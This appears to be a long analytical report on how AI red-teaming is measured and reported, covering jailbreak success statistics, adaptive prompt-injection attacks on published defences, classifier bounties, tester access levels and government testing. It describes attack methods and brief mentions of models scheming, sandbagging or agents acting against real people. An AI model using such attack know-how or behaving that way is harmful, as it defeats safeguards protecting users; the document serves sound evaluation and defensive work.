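Their main example is a 2023 study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established rival on the same model. The rival method ran a long search for each goal, but the researchers judged only one answer at the end. The new method collected 392 answers for each goal, and a program picked the most promising one to be judged. If each answer has just a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. The two success rates therefore cannot show which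 method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 forbidden requests. They varied the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words, and collected 49 answers to each request at every setting. The chance that any one answer was harmful stayed at about 20%, except at the most random settings. But the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer rose as the randomness increased.

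This can happen because an average hides differences between requests. Two systems might each give a harmful answer 1% of the time. On the first, every request has a 1% chance of working on each try, while on the second, one request in a hundred always works and the others never do. After 392 tries at each request, an attacker would have succeeded with about 98% of requests on the first system and 1% on the second. The formula applies to each request separately, so putting an average rate into it can give a badly wrong answer.

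Repetition alone was a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat up to 50 times each, without disguising them, and got at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of them. The best of 17 specialised jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, although the judging methods differed slightly. Researchers who present a new jailbreak should first show that it works better than repeating the plain request.

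Some of those 160 requests were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that an answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A high success rate on such a list is poor evidence that a system is dangerous.

Mistakes by the judge also distort the rate. If α is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the measured rate will on average be

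*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*).

In one of the paper's examples, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. Standardising the test would not remove this problem, so Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to report the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack method.

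Missed successes matter most when a test records no successes. If the judge recognises only half of the real successes, 3,000 attempts provide only as much evidence as 1,500 would with a judge that misses none, and the upper limit on *p* doubles to 0.2%.

### Attackers who learn

The formula also treats attempts like throws of a die, but a person who fails can work out why and try something better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested how much this matters for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. The defences' inventors had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, commonly after replaying a fixed list of known attacks or running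 a general-purpose attack program on a small budget.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences using attackers that adapted to each one. Some were programs that proposed an attack, received a score and tried to improve on it. The others were people in an online competition with more than 500 participants. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The table gives some of the prompt-injection results from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools to carry out office tasks.

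| Target | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON (compares two runs of the model) | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard (a filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

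The medians leave out cases in which the search failed within its limit of 800 tries. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, but the adaptive search broke it in three-quarters of cases. Giving the search the published design of the MELON defence raised its success rate against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B from 76% to 95%.

These results are strong evidence that a fixed list of attacks can make a weak defence look good. They are weaker evidence of how many real attackers would succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Against the filters, their search program also had access to the filter's confidence score for each verdict, which an outsider usually doesn't. They left out defences that make a model plan its actions before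 it reads untrusted text, since the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such defences suit only some tasks, but they show that adaptive attackers do not always succeed.

In the competition, the success rate per attempt differed greatly from the outcome of the whole campaign. Against MELON, at most 2.4% of participants' submissions succeeded on any of the six models, but participants still produced 69 successful attacks. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favored people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario while the program had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one did better than the program and two did worse.

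Even the direction of a difference in success rates can mislead. When the organisers protected Gemini 2.5 Flash with a filter called PromptGuard, the share of successful submissions rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The filter probably did not make the model easier to attack. Participants earned more points for shorter attacks, so anyone who had found a working attack had a reason to resubmit it in shorter versions. These resubmissions may explain the rise, and they would mean that the submissions were far from independent.

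Attackers also share what works. If one member of a forum finds a jailbreak after 5,000 attempts and posts it, the next member needs only one attempt. The relevant *k* for the company is then the total number of attempts by everyone who might share a discovery, which may be thousands of times what any individual would try.

The formula can also overstate the danger, because developers ban attackers and fix weaknesses. Wang and colleagues observe that the harder single-message attacks seem to exploit isolated flaws that developers can patch quickly. Because *p* may fall as well as rise during a campaign, the formula gives only a starting point.

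Testers' habits often make their attempts less varied than one would expect from the count. Three thousand rewordings of one idea are closer to a single attempt than to 3,000 independent ones. A test can also find no failures just because the testers didn't adapt their attacks to the target. In their study of instructions, Feffer and colleagues found that the attacking model's first drafts failed, and they got usable results only after a program refined the drafts against the targets.

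Fixed tests also become outdated. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a large public competition that found widespread policy violations by AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. Its organisers released a benchmark so that others could test for the same problems. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a later competition, held with leading developers and the British and American government institutes, that addressed the weakness of such benchmarks. According to the paper, attacks and defences change so fast that existing fixed benchmarks still contain attacks aimed at older generations of models. In this competition, an attack succeeded only if it also stayed hidden from the user. If an email assistant leaked the price list and then mentioned it to the employee, the attack would not count, so the results are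 not comparable with those of a contest that counts every leak.

### Thousands of hours against one defence

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on red-teaming effort. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on nearly all the forbidden requests in a subject area. These jailbreaks matter most for weapons, because an amateur would need reliable answers to many questions in a row to build one.

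*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month bounty on a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people from 800 applicants and estimates that 183 took an active part. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for using one jailbreak to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the system's architecture to them and, for most of the programme, told them which answers had passed and let them try again. Based on usage logs and participants' own reports, they spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate may be too high because it relies on self-reported hours.

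Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nine reports met that threshold on more than six questions, but none gave full detail on more than five. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest, so a developer that chose only hard questions would have got a better result from the same defence.

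The effort was impressive, but the prototype was impractical because it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. The blogger Simon Willison objected to the all-or-nothing goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still expose a worrying gap. His criticism of the headline is fair, but the full paper includes the partial successes, which make the result much easier to interpret.

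Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded model from 3 to 10 February 2025, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the project's web page, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. For five days nobody got it to answer all eight questions. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic would again have seen no participant succeed, which is one reason to be wary when a developer allows only a short test.

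The campaign succeeded despite a success rate per exchange below 0.0004%. One exercise found no universal jailbreak and the other found one, but that difference does not show that the first system was stronger. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random at a rate of one per 3,700 hours, a search lasting 4,720 hours would find none about 28% of the time. This is only a rough check, because the exercises used different filters, questions and participants.

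Anthropic noted that the public challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses.

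*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of the filters under similar bounties. It counted a find as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Queries by testers | High-risk finds | Finds per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
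|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | None |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | None |

Dividing finds by queries is a sensible way to allow for unequal effort, but the number of finds is small. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 high-risk finds on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The final version had one, which took 30 hours out of an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. The figures therefore suggest that the final version is stronger but don't firmly establish it.

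Bounty hunters made 569,000 queries against the two-stage filter without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The experts apparently succeeded because of their skill and tools, where the bounty hunters' many queries had failed. A reader who knew only the number of queries would have wrongly concluded that the filter could withstand universal jailbreaks.

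### Time to a first jailbreak

Skilled testers usually succeed eventually, so some now measure how long it takes them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but that experts needed 40 times longer to find one for biological misuse in one model than in another released six months earlier. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI staff member Davies (2025) gives the times as about ten minutes for the earlier model and seven hours for the later one.

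This comparison is more informative than a label of "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", which would have put both models in the same category. It also gives a rough estimate of the effort an attack takes, but it covers two models and one type of harm. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the same change more broadly, as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations".

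Davies reports that the same model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He also says that models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, as capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards.

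The same number of hours can represent different amounts of effort. A team that has broken similar models before will probably be faster, so a single time to first success is weak evidence of how long the next team would need. AISI's seven hours and the 30 hours in Anthropic's bounty came from different testers, systems and criteria, so they do not show which model was better protected. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software does the searching, a threat model also has to specify computing time and the number of queries the attacker can make before a ban.

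### Reporting a clean result

A developer that announces "no successful attack" should publish at least the details below so that readers can judge how likely the testers were to find a weakness.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts, what counted as one, and how many different approaches the testers tried | Sets the limit from the rule of three, and shows how far to trust it |
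| Hours worked, over how many days, and who set the deadline | A test may end just before the first success |
| The testers' skills, tools and rewards | Experts with automated tools may succeed where a large crowd fails |
| What testers knew about the defences, what feedback they got, and whether they could try again | Distinguishes an adaptive attack from a fixed list |
| The goals and the exact test for success, with the judge's error rates | A strict threshold or a poor judge can hide successes |
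| Partial successes | Shows how close the testers came |
| The version tested, the safeguards switched on, and any bans or fixes during the test | Identifies the system to which the result applies |
| The attacker the test represents, and how many attempts that attacker could make | Allows readers to turn a rate per attempt into the chance that a campaign succeeds |

Feffer and colleagues also want the testers' instructions reported, because they consider the results uninterpretable without them. Some of this information could help an attacker, but a developer can usually report the number of attempts, the hours spent and the criterion for success without revealing how any attack worked.

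An adequate report on the email assistant might read as follows. Two experienced testers from an outside firm spent 120 hours over three weeks and sent 3,000 messages from outside the company, using about 40 approaches. They knew the assistant's instructions, saw its replies and could revise their messages. The mail filter was on, but the security staff had agreed not to block anyone. An attack counted as successful if the price list reached an outside mailbox. The testers checked this by hand, and it never happened. In four cases the assistant wrote a reply containing the prices and the filter stopped it. Those four replies are more useful to the company than the 3,000 failures, because they show that its prices were safe only as long as the filter worked.

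## What testers are given access to

The testers in that example knew the email assistant's instructions, and the security staff had agreed not to block them. The competitor would have neither advantage. The developer largely decides whether testers get such advantages, since it chooses whether to lift a ban, switch off a filter or hand over a document.

Outside testers used to get little more access than ordinary users. With this "black-box" access, a tester can send inputs and read outputs but cannot look inside the model. "White-box" access includes the weights. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit, though most outside audits of leading models relied on it at the time. Some developers have since given outside testers much more access. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside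 assessors by default get models and information that are public or ready for release, with deeper access when an evaluation requires it.

### Six levels of access

| Access | What the tester gets | What a success shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | An ordinary account, with all filters, limits and bans in force | Any customer could do the same | This tester did not get through before time ran out or a ban ended the attempt |
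| Interface without bans or rate limits | The same filters, but the tester can carry on after setting them off | Someone who keeps trying can beat the filters and refusals | The filters withstood this much effort |
| Reduced-safeguard model | A model with some or all safeguards removed | The model is able to do the harmful task | The model probably lacks the ability, so a jailbreak would gain little |
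| Workings of the safeguards | The design of the filters, the rules they enforce, and switches for turning parts off | A particular part has a particular weakness | The safeguard may hold even against someone who knows how it works |
| Weights | The trained model itself, which the tester can alter | Someone who stole or downloaded the model could make it do this | Retraining on this scale did not produce the ability |
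| Internal documents and staff | Records, code, training data, and conversations with engineers | The developer's account of its own safety work is wrong somewhere | The records support that account, if they are complete |

These kinds of access are only loosely ordered, since a tester may meet the developer's engineers every week without ever having the model's weights. A tester with more access also does not automatically learn more about what customers can do, because only a test of the public product shows that directly.

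Outsiders do find serious flaws in released products. The security firm Zenity found one that gave an attacker a hidden AI agent, which carried out orders and emailed back the results. Townsend reports in SecurityWeek that Zenity told OpenAI about the flaw on 4 June 2026 and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June.

Failed attacks on the public product are harder to interpret. Suppose a chatbot suspends any account after 20 suspicious messages. A tester with an ordinary account learns that the ban works, but not what the 21st message would have done. If the developer lifts the ban, the tester can find out how strong the filters are, but someone must count the suspicious messages to determine whether a real customer could have got that far.

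Testers who have a version of a model with reduced safeguards can check whether it fails at harmful tasks because it lacks the ability or because the safeguards stop it. OpenAI had outside organisations test GPT-5 for biological and cyber risks with and without its safeguards. If a model completes 3 of 100 harmful tasks with safeguards, a tester who has only that version can't tell why the number is so low. If the model completes 60 without them, the safeguards are stopping nearly all of the harm. If it completes only 4, it is harmless mostly because it is incapable, and the next, more capable model may not be harmless.

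OpenAI also gave a panel of biology experts a "helpful-only" model, which answers even harmful requests. The experts worked through their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help an expert compared with a novice. Their judgments about novices are informed opinion, which is weaker evidence than testing novices directly.

AISI's tests on the simulated network Zero Energy also used models with their safeguards disabled. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra had a median cost of $168, over 15.4 hours. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' capabilities, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports, and larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. The models might do worse against a real company, because the simulated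 network had no human defenders and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Access to a safeguard's inner workings helps testers explain a failure as well as observe it. If the email assistant leaks the price list, a tester who can turn off one part at a time can find out whether the model failed to follow its instructions, the filter missed the prices, or nobody had connected the filter to that kind of message. Some of OpenAI's assessors could also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They checked it for signs that the model was scheming or deliberately underperforming, which its answers alone might not reveal.

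Testers most need access to a model's weights when the developer plans to publish them or fears that someone will steal them. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it for harmful purposes to estimate the most harm an attacker could do with it. It asked outside assessors to review this work over several weeks, because few organisations outside the major developers have the computers and expertise to repeat it. OpenAI changed the final retraining process in response to their recommendations. However, reviewers depend on the developer's records, and testers who have the weights but too little computing power cannot do much with them.

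OpenAI extended access further in November 2026, when it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for assessments inside the company. Depending on the evaluation, assessors may receive versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems, and may talk to the staff responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will use records of flagged behaviour and of OpenAI's interventions to judge whether existing safeguards would detect a model that secretly worked against its developer, which outside testers could not determine through chat access alone.

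### Why testers may need more access than attackers

It seems natural to give a simulated attacker exactly what a real one would have. The argument against doing so starts from the shortage of time:

1. A developer wants to know what attackers will find over the whole period in which a system is in use.
2. Attackers will together spend many more hours on the system than testers can.
3. With equal access and equal skill, people who spend more hours find more flaws.
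4. So testers who have only an attacker's access will miss flaws that attackers later find.
5. Extra access lets testers find the same flaws in fewer hours.
6. So testers with extra access will come closer to finding what attackers will find.

If testers have far fewer hours than attackers, extra access must make them much faster to give them the same chance of finding a flaw. Suppose outsiders find a certain flaw at random, after *m* hours of work on average, and extra access makes testers *a* times faster. Testers who work for *h* hours then have a 1 − e^(−*ah*/*m*) chance of finding it. If *m* is 10,000 and attackers together spend 10,000 hours, the attackers have a 63% chance. Testers with 200 hours and no extra access have a 2% chance. If access makes them ten times faster, their chance rises to 18%, and they would need to be fifty times faster to match the attackers.

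The second premise is strongest for a public chatbot, which may have millions of users who can share what they find. It is weaker for a product with a few dozen known customers. Bans and quick repairs also reduce the time attackers can usefully spend. The third premise assumes equal skill, but the specialists at a government institute are probably more skilled than most attackers, which makes up for some of the time they lack.

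Some evidence supports the fifth premise. Nasr and colleagues' automated attacker did better when it had access to a defence's published design. OpenAI acknowledges that privileged access made AISI's red-teaming more efficient, but it gives no figure that could be used as the value of *a*.

The final step tacitly assumes that extra access leads testers to the flaws that attackers would find, but it may lead them to different ones. A tester who has the filter's source code may spend three weeks on errors visible only in the code, while the competitor telephones a new employee. The argument therefore supports giving testers more access than attackers have, but testers should still spend part of their time attacking from an ordinary account.

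Privileged access also carries risks. A thief could immediately misuse a stolen helpful-only model, and a description of the filters would help anyone trying to get past them. OpenAI requires strict security for this kind of access, which not every competent tester can provide. A developer may therefore have a good reason to refuse a request, but a developer that did not want to learn what testers would find could give the same reason.

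### Are flaws found with privileged access realistic?

A developer can dismiss an awkward finding by pointing out that no real attacker had the tester's advantages. Whether this is fair depends on whether the tester needed those advantages only to find the flaw or also to exploit it.

Suppose the testers read the rules of the email assistant's filter and notice that it never checks attachments. They write to the assistant from outside, and it sends them the price list as an attachment. They needed the rules only to notice the gap. The competitor could exploit it without seeing the rules, perhaps after a lucky guess or a conversation with a former employee.

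Suppose the testers find a wording that makes the assistant reveal the prices, but only while the filter is off. When the filter is on, it blocks the reply, so the competitor could not currently use this attack. The company has still learned that it relies entirely on the filter to stop this attack, and that an update that broke the filter would expose its prices.

Testers can usually tell these cases apart by repeating the finished attack from an ordinary account with every defence switched on. If the attack works, the objection is much weaker, because only the way the testers discovered the flaw was unrealistic. If it fails, the report should name the defence that stopped it.

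Repeating the attack is an incomplete test, because a polished attack may set off no alarms even though the testers set off hundreds while developing it. An ordinary user who set off that many might have lost the account long before finishing. But an attacker could spread the work over many accounts, or practise on a similar system elsewhere and use the result only once. A large number of alarms therefore makes it less likely, but not impossible, that attackers will discover the flaw.

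A report on the attachment flaw could answer the objection in advance by stating the following. The figures are invented.

| What to report | The attachment flaw |
|---|---|
| Access used to find it | The filter's written rules |
| Access needed to use it | An outside email address |
| Result from an ordinary account with all defences on | The price list got out in 7 of 10 attempts |
| Alarms | 31 during development, none in the final attempts |
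| How an outsider might discover it | By guessing, or from someone who knows the rules |
| State of repair | Fixed after two days; the same attack then failed 50 times |

A reader can then judge how important the flaw is without having to accept either the testers' alarm or the developer's reassurance. If the report said only that "testers with privileged access extracted confidential data", each side could interpret the finding as it liked.

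### What CAISI and AISI found at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the most detailed account of government testers with this kind of access. It describes two projects in which the testers had different access and looked for different things.

The American centre, CAISI, examined ChatGPT Agent, a product in which a model operates a computer and websites for the user. CAISI had early access, which helped its team understand how the system was built. It later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where they had logged in.

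CAISI at first thought that attackers could not exploit these two flaws, because the product's other security measures would stop them. On further analysis, it found a way past those measures by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, which NIST, CAISI's parent institute, classes as a form of prompt injection. The combined attack succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

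An attack that works half the time is serious because three independent attempts would succeed at least once about 88% of the time. OpenAI does not state how many attempts the figure is based on, or how long CAISI took to develop the attack. The objection about realism is fairly weak here because CAISI attacked the released product. Early access may have saved CAISI time, but OpenAI does not claim that the attack depended on that access. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent itself in its search, and paying customers could use it too.

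The attack relied on two traditional security flaws. A penetration tester might have recorded them as unexploitable, and a tester who only typed prompts would probably not have found them. This is good evidence for testing the whole system, although it is a single case that OpenAI chose to publish.

The British institute looked at something else, OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Its work began in May 2025 and continued through the release of both products that summer. OpenAI gave AISI:

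- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- helpful-only versions of its models
- its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations for danger
- tests with selected safeguards, including account bans, switched off.

The list covers three of the six levels in the table above: an interface without bans, a reduced-safeguard model and the workings of the safeguards. AISI also had part of a fourth, access to internal documents and staff. It read OpenAI's guidance on biological misuse and met the company's teams about once a week. The weights are not on the list. A helpful-only model never refuses, so when testers get no answer, they know a filter blocked it. They can also read the monitor's chain of thought to see why it let a message through, which would otherwise take many attempts to work out.

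AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds of attacks. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to repair the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain its filters. AISI found universal jailbreaks against the monitoring systems both by hand and with automated tools, and OpenAI then used these jailbreaks to measure improvements. AISI also found faults in the product's configuration that let harmful material bypass the moderation system on its way in or out. Such a gap, like the unchecked attachments in the invented example, may be hard to find from outside but easy to use once someone knows about it.

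OpenAI states that real attackers would not have AISI's tools, information or freedom from bans, and would find some of the failures much harder to discover, but it does not dismiss the reports for this reason. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off many alarms. OpenAI infers that it would probably detect anyone developing such an attack through its monitoring and eventually ban them.

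That inference is reasonable for an attacker with one account but weaker for an attacker with many, and AISI could not test it directly in sessions where the ban system was off. OpenAI publishes no before-and-after measurement, so readers cannot tell how large the improvement was. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both OpenAI and Anthropic provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but it adds no results. Everyone who described the collaboration had taken part in it and had an interest in its success, although a developer has little reason to invent more than a dozen flaws in its own products.

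OpenAI concluded that a continuing collaboration can yield more than a single pre-launch test does. Its account partly supports this, since repeated rounds let AISI check whether the fixes worked. Repeated rounds can also make testers dependent on the developer's goodwill, because a developer that grants access month by month can withdraw it.

### The CAISI agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024, which it had since renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

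Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before their public release, assess them again afterward, and carry out related research. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards so that CAISI can measure dangerous abilities directly. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and testing can happen in classified environments. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

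Classified testing could make the simulated attacker more realistic, because officials who know from secret intelligence how a foreign service works can imitate it better than a contractor who relies on news reports. But outsiders cannot check the result, so if they were told that a model had passed, they would have to trust both the test and the agency.

The announcement also leaves a good deal to the developers' discretion. NIST writes "frequently" rather than "always", and specifies no minimum period of access and no consequence for a company that releases a model before CAISI has finished. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by the autumn. The White House finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but had not released the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. The public therefore cannot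 judge what the American testers do with their access, however good it may be.

### The models that AISI did not get

In September 2026, there were gaps in AISI's pre-release access to four models: Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, launched on 1 September, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. The three later models fell under the White House's request to wait for American tests, according to reports cited by ITPro.

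The evidence is stronger for Mythos 5.1, because AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. For the later models, the evidence comes mainly from Politico's unnamed sources. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House had made the request, but this does not prove that both companies complied in every case. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

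None of the reported reasons concerned the quality of AISI's work. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to review the models and make sure US systems were secure before American partners received them. The official described this as policy for "every new frontier model". Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* also quotes Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, but according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Anthropic gave AISI no explanation for the restriction. British officials quoted by the Financial Times saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

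The official's account is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Perhaps American agencies had already finished with Astra, or perhaps the policy was newer than the official suggested. Either way, others besides the developers were deciding what testers could see.

De Zoete replied that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models, and that its relationships let it test models that "represent industry-wide capability jumps". On this view, AISI can miss one model without much loss if it has tested another of similar ability. The argument is fairly good for capabilities. If Astra can break into a certain kind of network, a rival model of the same generation may well be able to do the same. The argument fails for safeguards, because each developer builds its own filters and sets its own rules for banning users, so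 testing Astra can't show whether Anthropic's filters work.

The practical loss may have been smaller than it appears, because some of AISI's most sensitive tests might have had to wait even if both companies had handed over everything. AISI had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of its tests acted against real people, and it could resume most of its evaluation work only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). No published report gives the pause as a reason for withholding the models.

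Once a model is on sale, an institute can test it as a customer would. It can look for jailbreaks in the final product with the bans in force, which is in some ways more realistic than testing a prototype. It can also ask the model questions that the developer has never seen. A spokesman for Scale AI told FedScoop that governments need their own tests of this kind because models learn the widely circulated ones. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent also targeted a released product. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that testing after release is a normal part of AISI's work, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

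A late test cannot prevent harm that happens before it. If testers find a universal jailbreak two weeks after a launch, attackers have had the same two weeks to find it. Testers with only customer access also get no helpful-only version, so when the model fails to complete a dangerous task, they may not know whether it refused or was unable. The developer could supply that version after release, but the institute would then depend on the developer's cooperation again.

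AISI had even less access to Mythos 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes it as a model with relaxed safeguards, restricted to approved participants in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. American organisations in the programme could use the model, but the British government's testers could not buy an account or examine it at all. Keeping the model from the general public lowers the risk of casual misuse, but it does not show whether an attacker could get in with a participant's stolen account.

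The American government reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also reports his warning that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be realistic about how long any such arrangement will last.

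Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should prepare for further interruptions. They want it to help British testing firms grow and to do more research itself, for instance on identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. This would make the institute useful even without early access to models, though the work would not establish whether an upcoming model is safe to release.

The public might not learn of another refusal. In January 2026, an MP asked which developers had given AISI their latest models before release. Narayan answered that the government does not give a running commentary on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The September gaps became public through press leaks and a letter to a committee. When a developer says that a government institute has tested its models, readers should look for the model's name, the date, and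 the kind of access the institute had.

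## How developers resist or weaken a test

Even testers with excellent access depend on the developer to let them use it. Resistance is action inside the developer's organisation to prevent, stop or discredit a test. Dilution means weakening a test that still goes ahead, so that it shows less than it appears to.

If the sales director cancels the test of the email assistant because a bad result might delay a contract, the company is resisting the test. The company would be diluting the test if it let the test go ahead but forbade the testers to send attachments, and then announced only that the assistant withstood two weeks of attacks.

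Scoping a test means choosing what it will cover, which is different from resisting or weakening it. No team can try everything in two weeks, so the company may tell it to concentrate on plain email. This is legitimate as long as the company claims only that attacks by plain email failed.

### Seventeen practitioners in China

The most direct evidence of resistance comes from *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), which draws on interviews with 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI for harm to users or worked closely with people who did. They included testers at technology companies and outsourcing firms, engineers who red-teamed alongside other duties, a product manager, five university researchers and an outside expert on risk. Ren, Cheon and Li recruited them through LinkedIn, X, WeChat, Discord and referrals from the first participants. The participants' average age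 was 26, two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience.

Eleven participants described red-teaming that began only after the software had been built, and four described a start just before release. By then, a serious finding could mean an expensive redesign and a missed deadline. One participant (P7) said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. He described a government project in which six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another participant belonged to a red team of four part-time interns. Junior staff and interns may find it hard to insist on an unwelcome result.

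Some organisations had reduced the test to checking for words on a list. The outside expert, P13, received four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four colleagues divided a similar list among themselves and, according to one of them, never discussed anything beyond it. A chatbot could pass such a test while giving dangerous medical advice, as long as the advice contained none of the listed words. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety because it did not want to be the least.

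Familiarity with the developers also narrowed the range of attacks that red-teamers tried. P5, a university researcher, said that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults in the training and become less creative. P13's manager told the red team to avoid any attack already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. The engineers may have fixed many of them, but checking whether a fix works is part of a red team's job.

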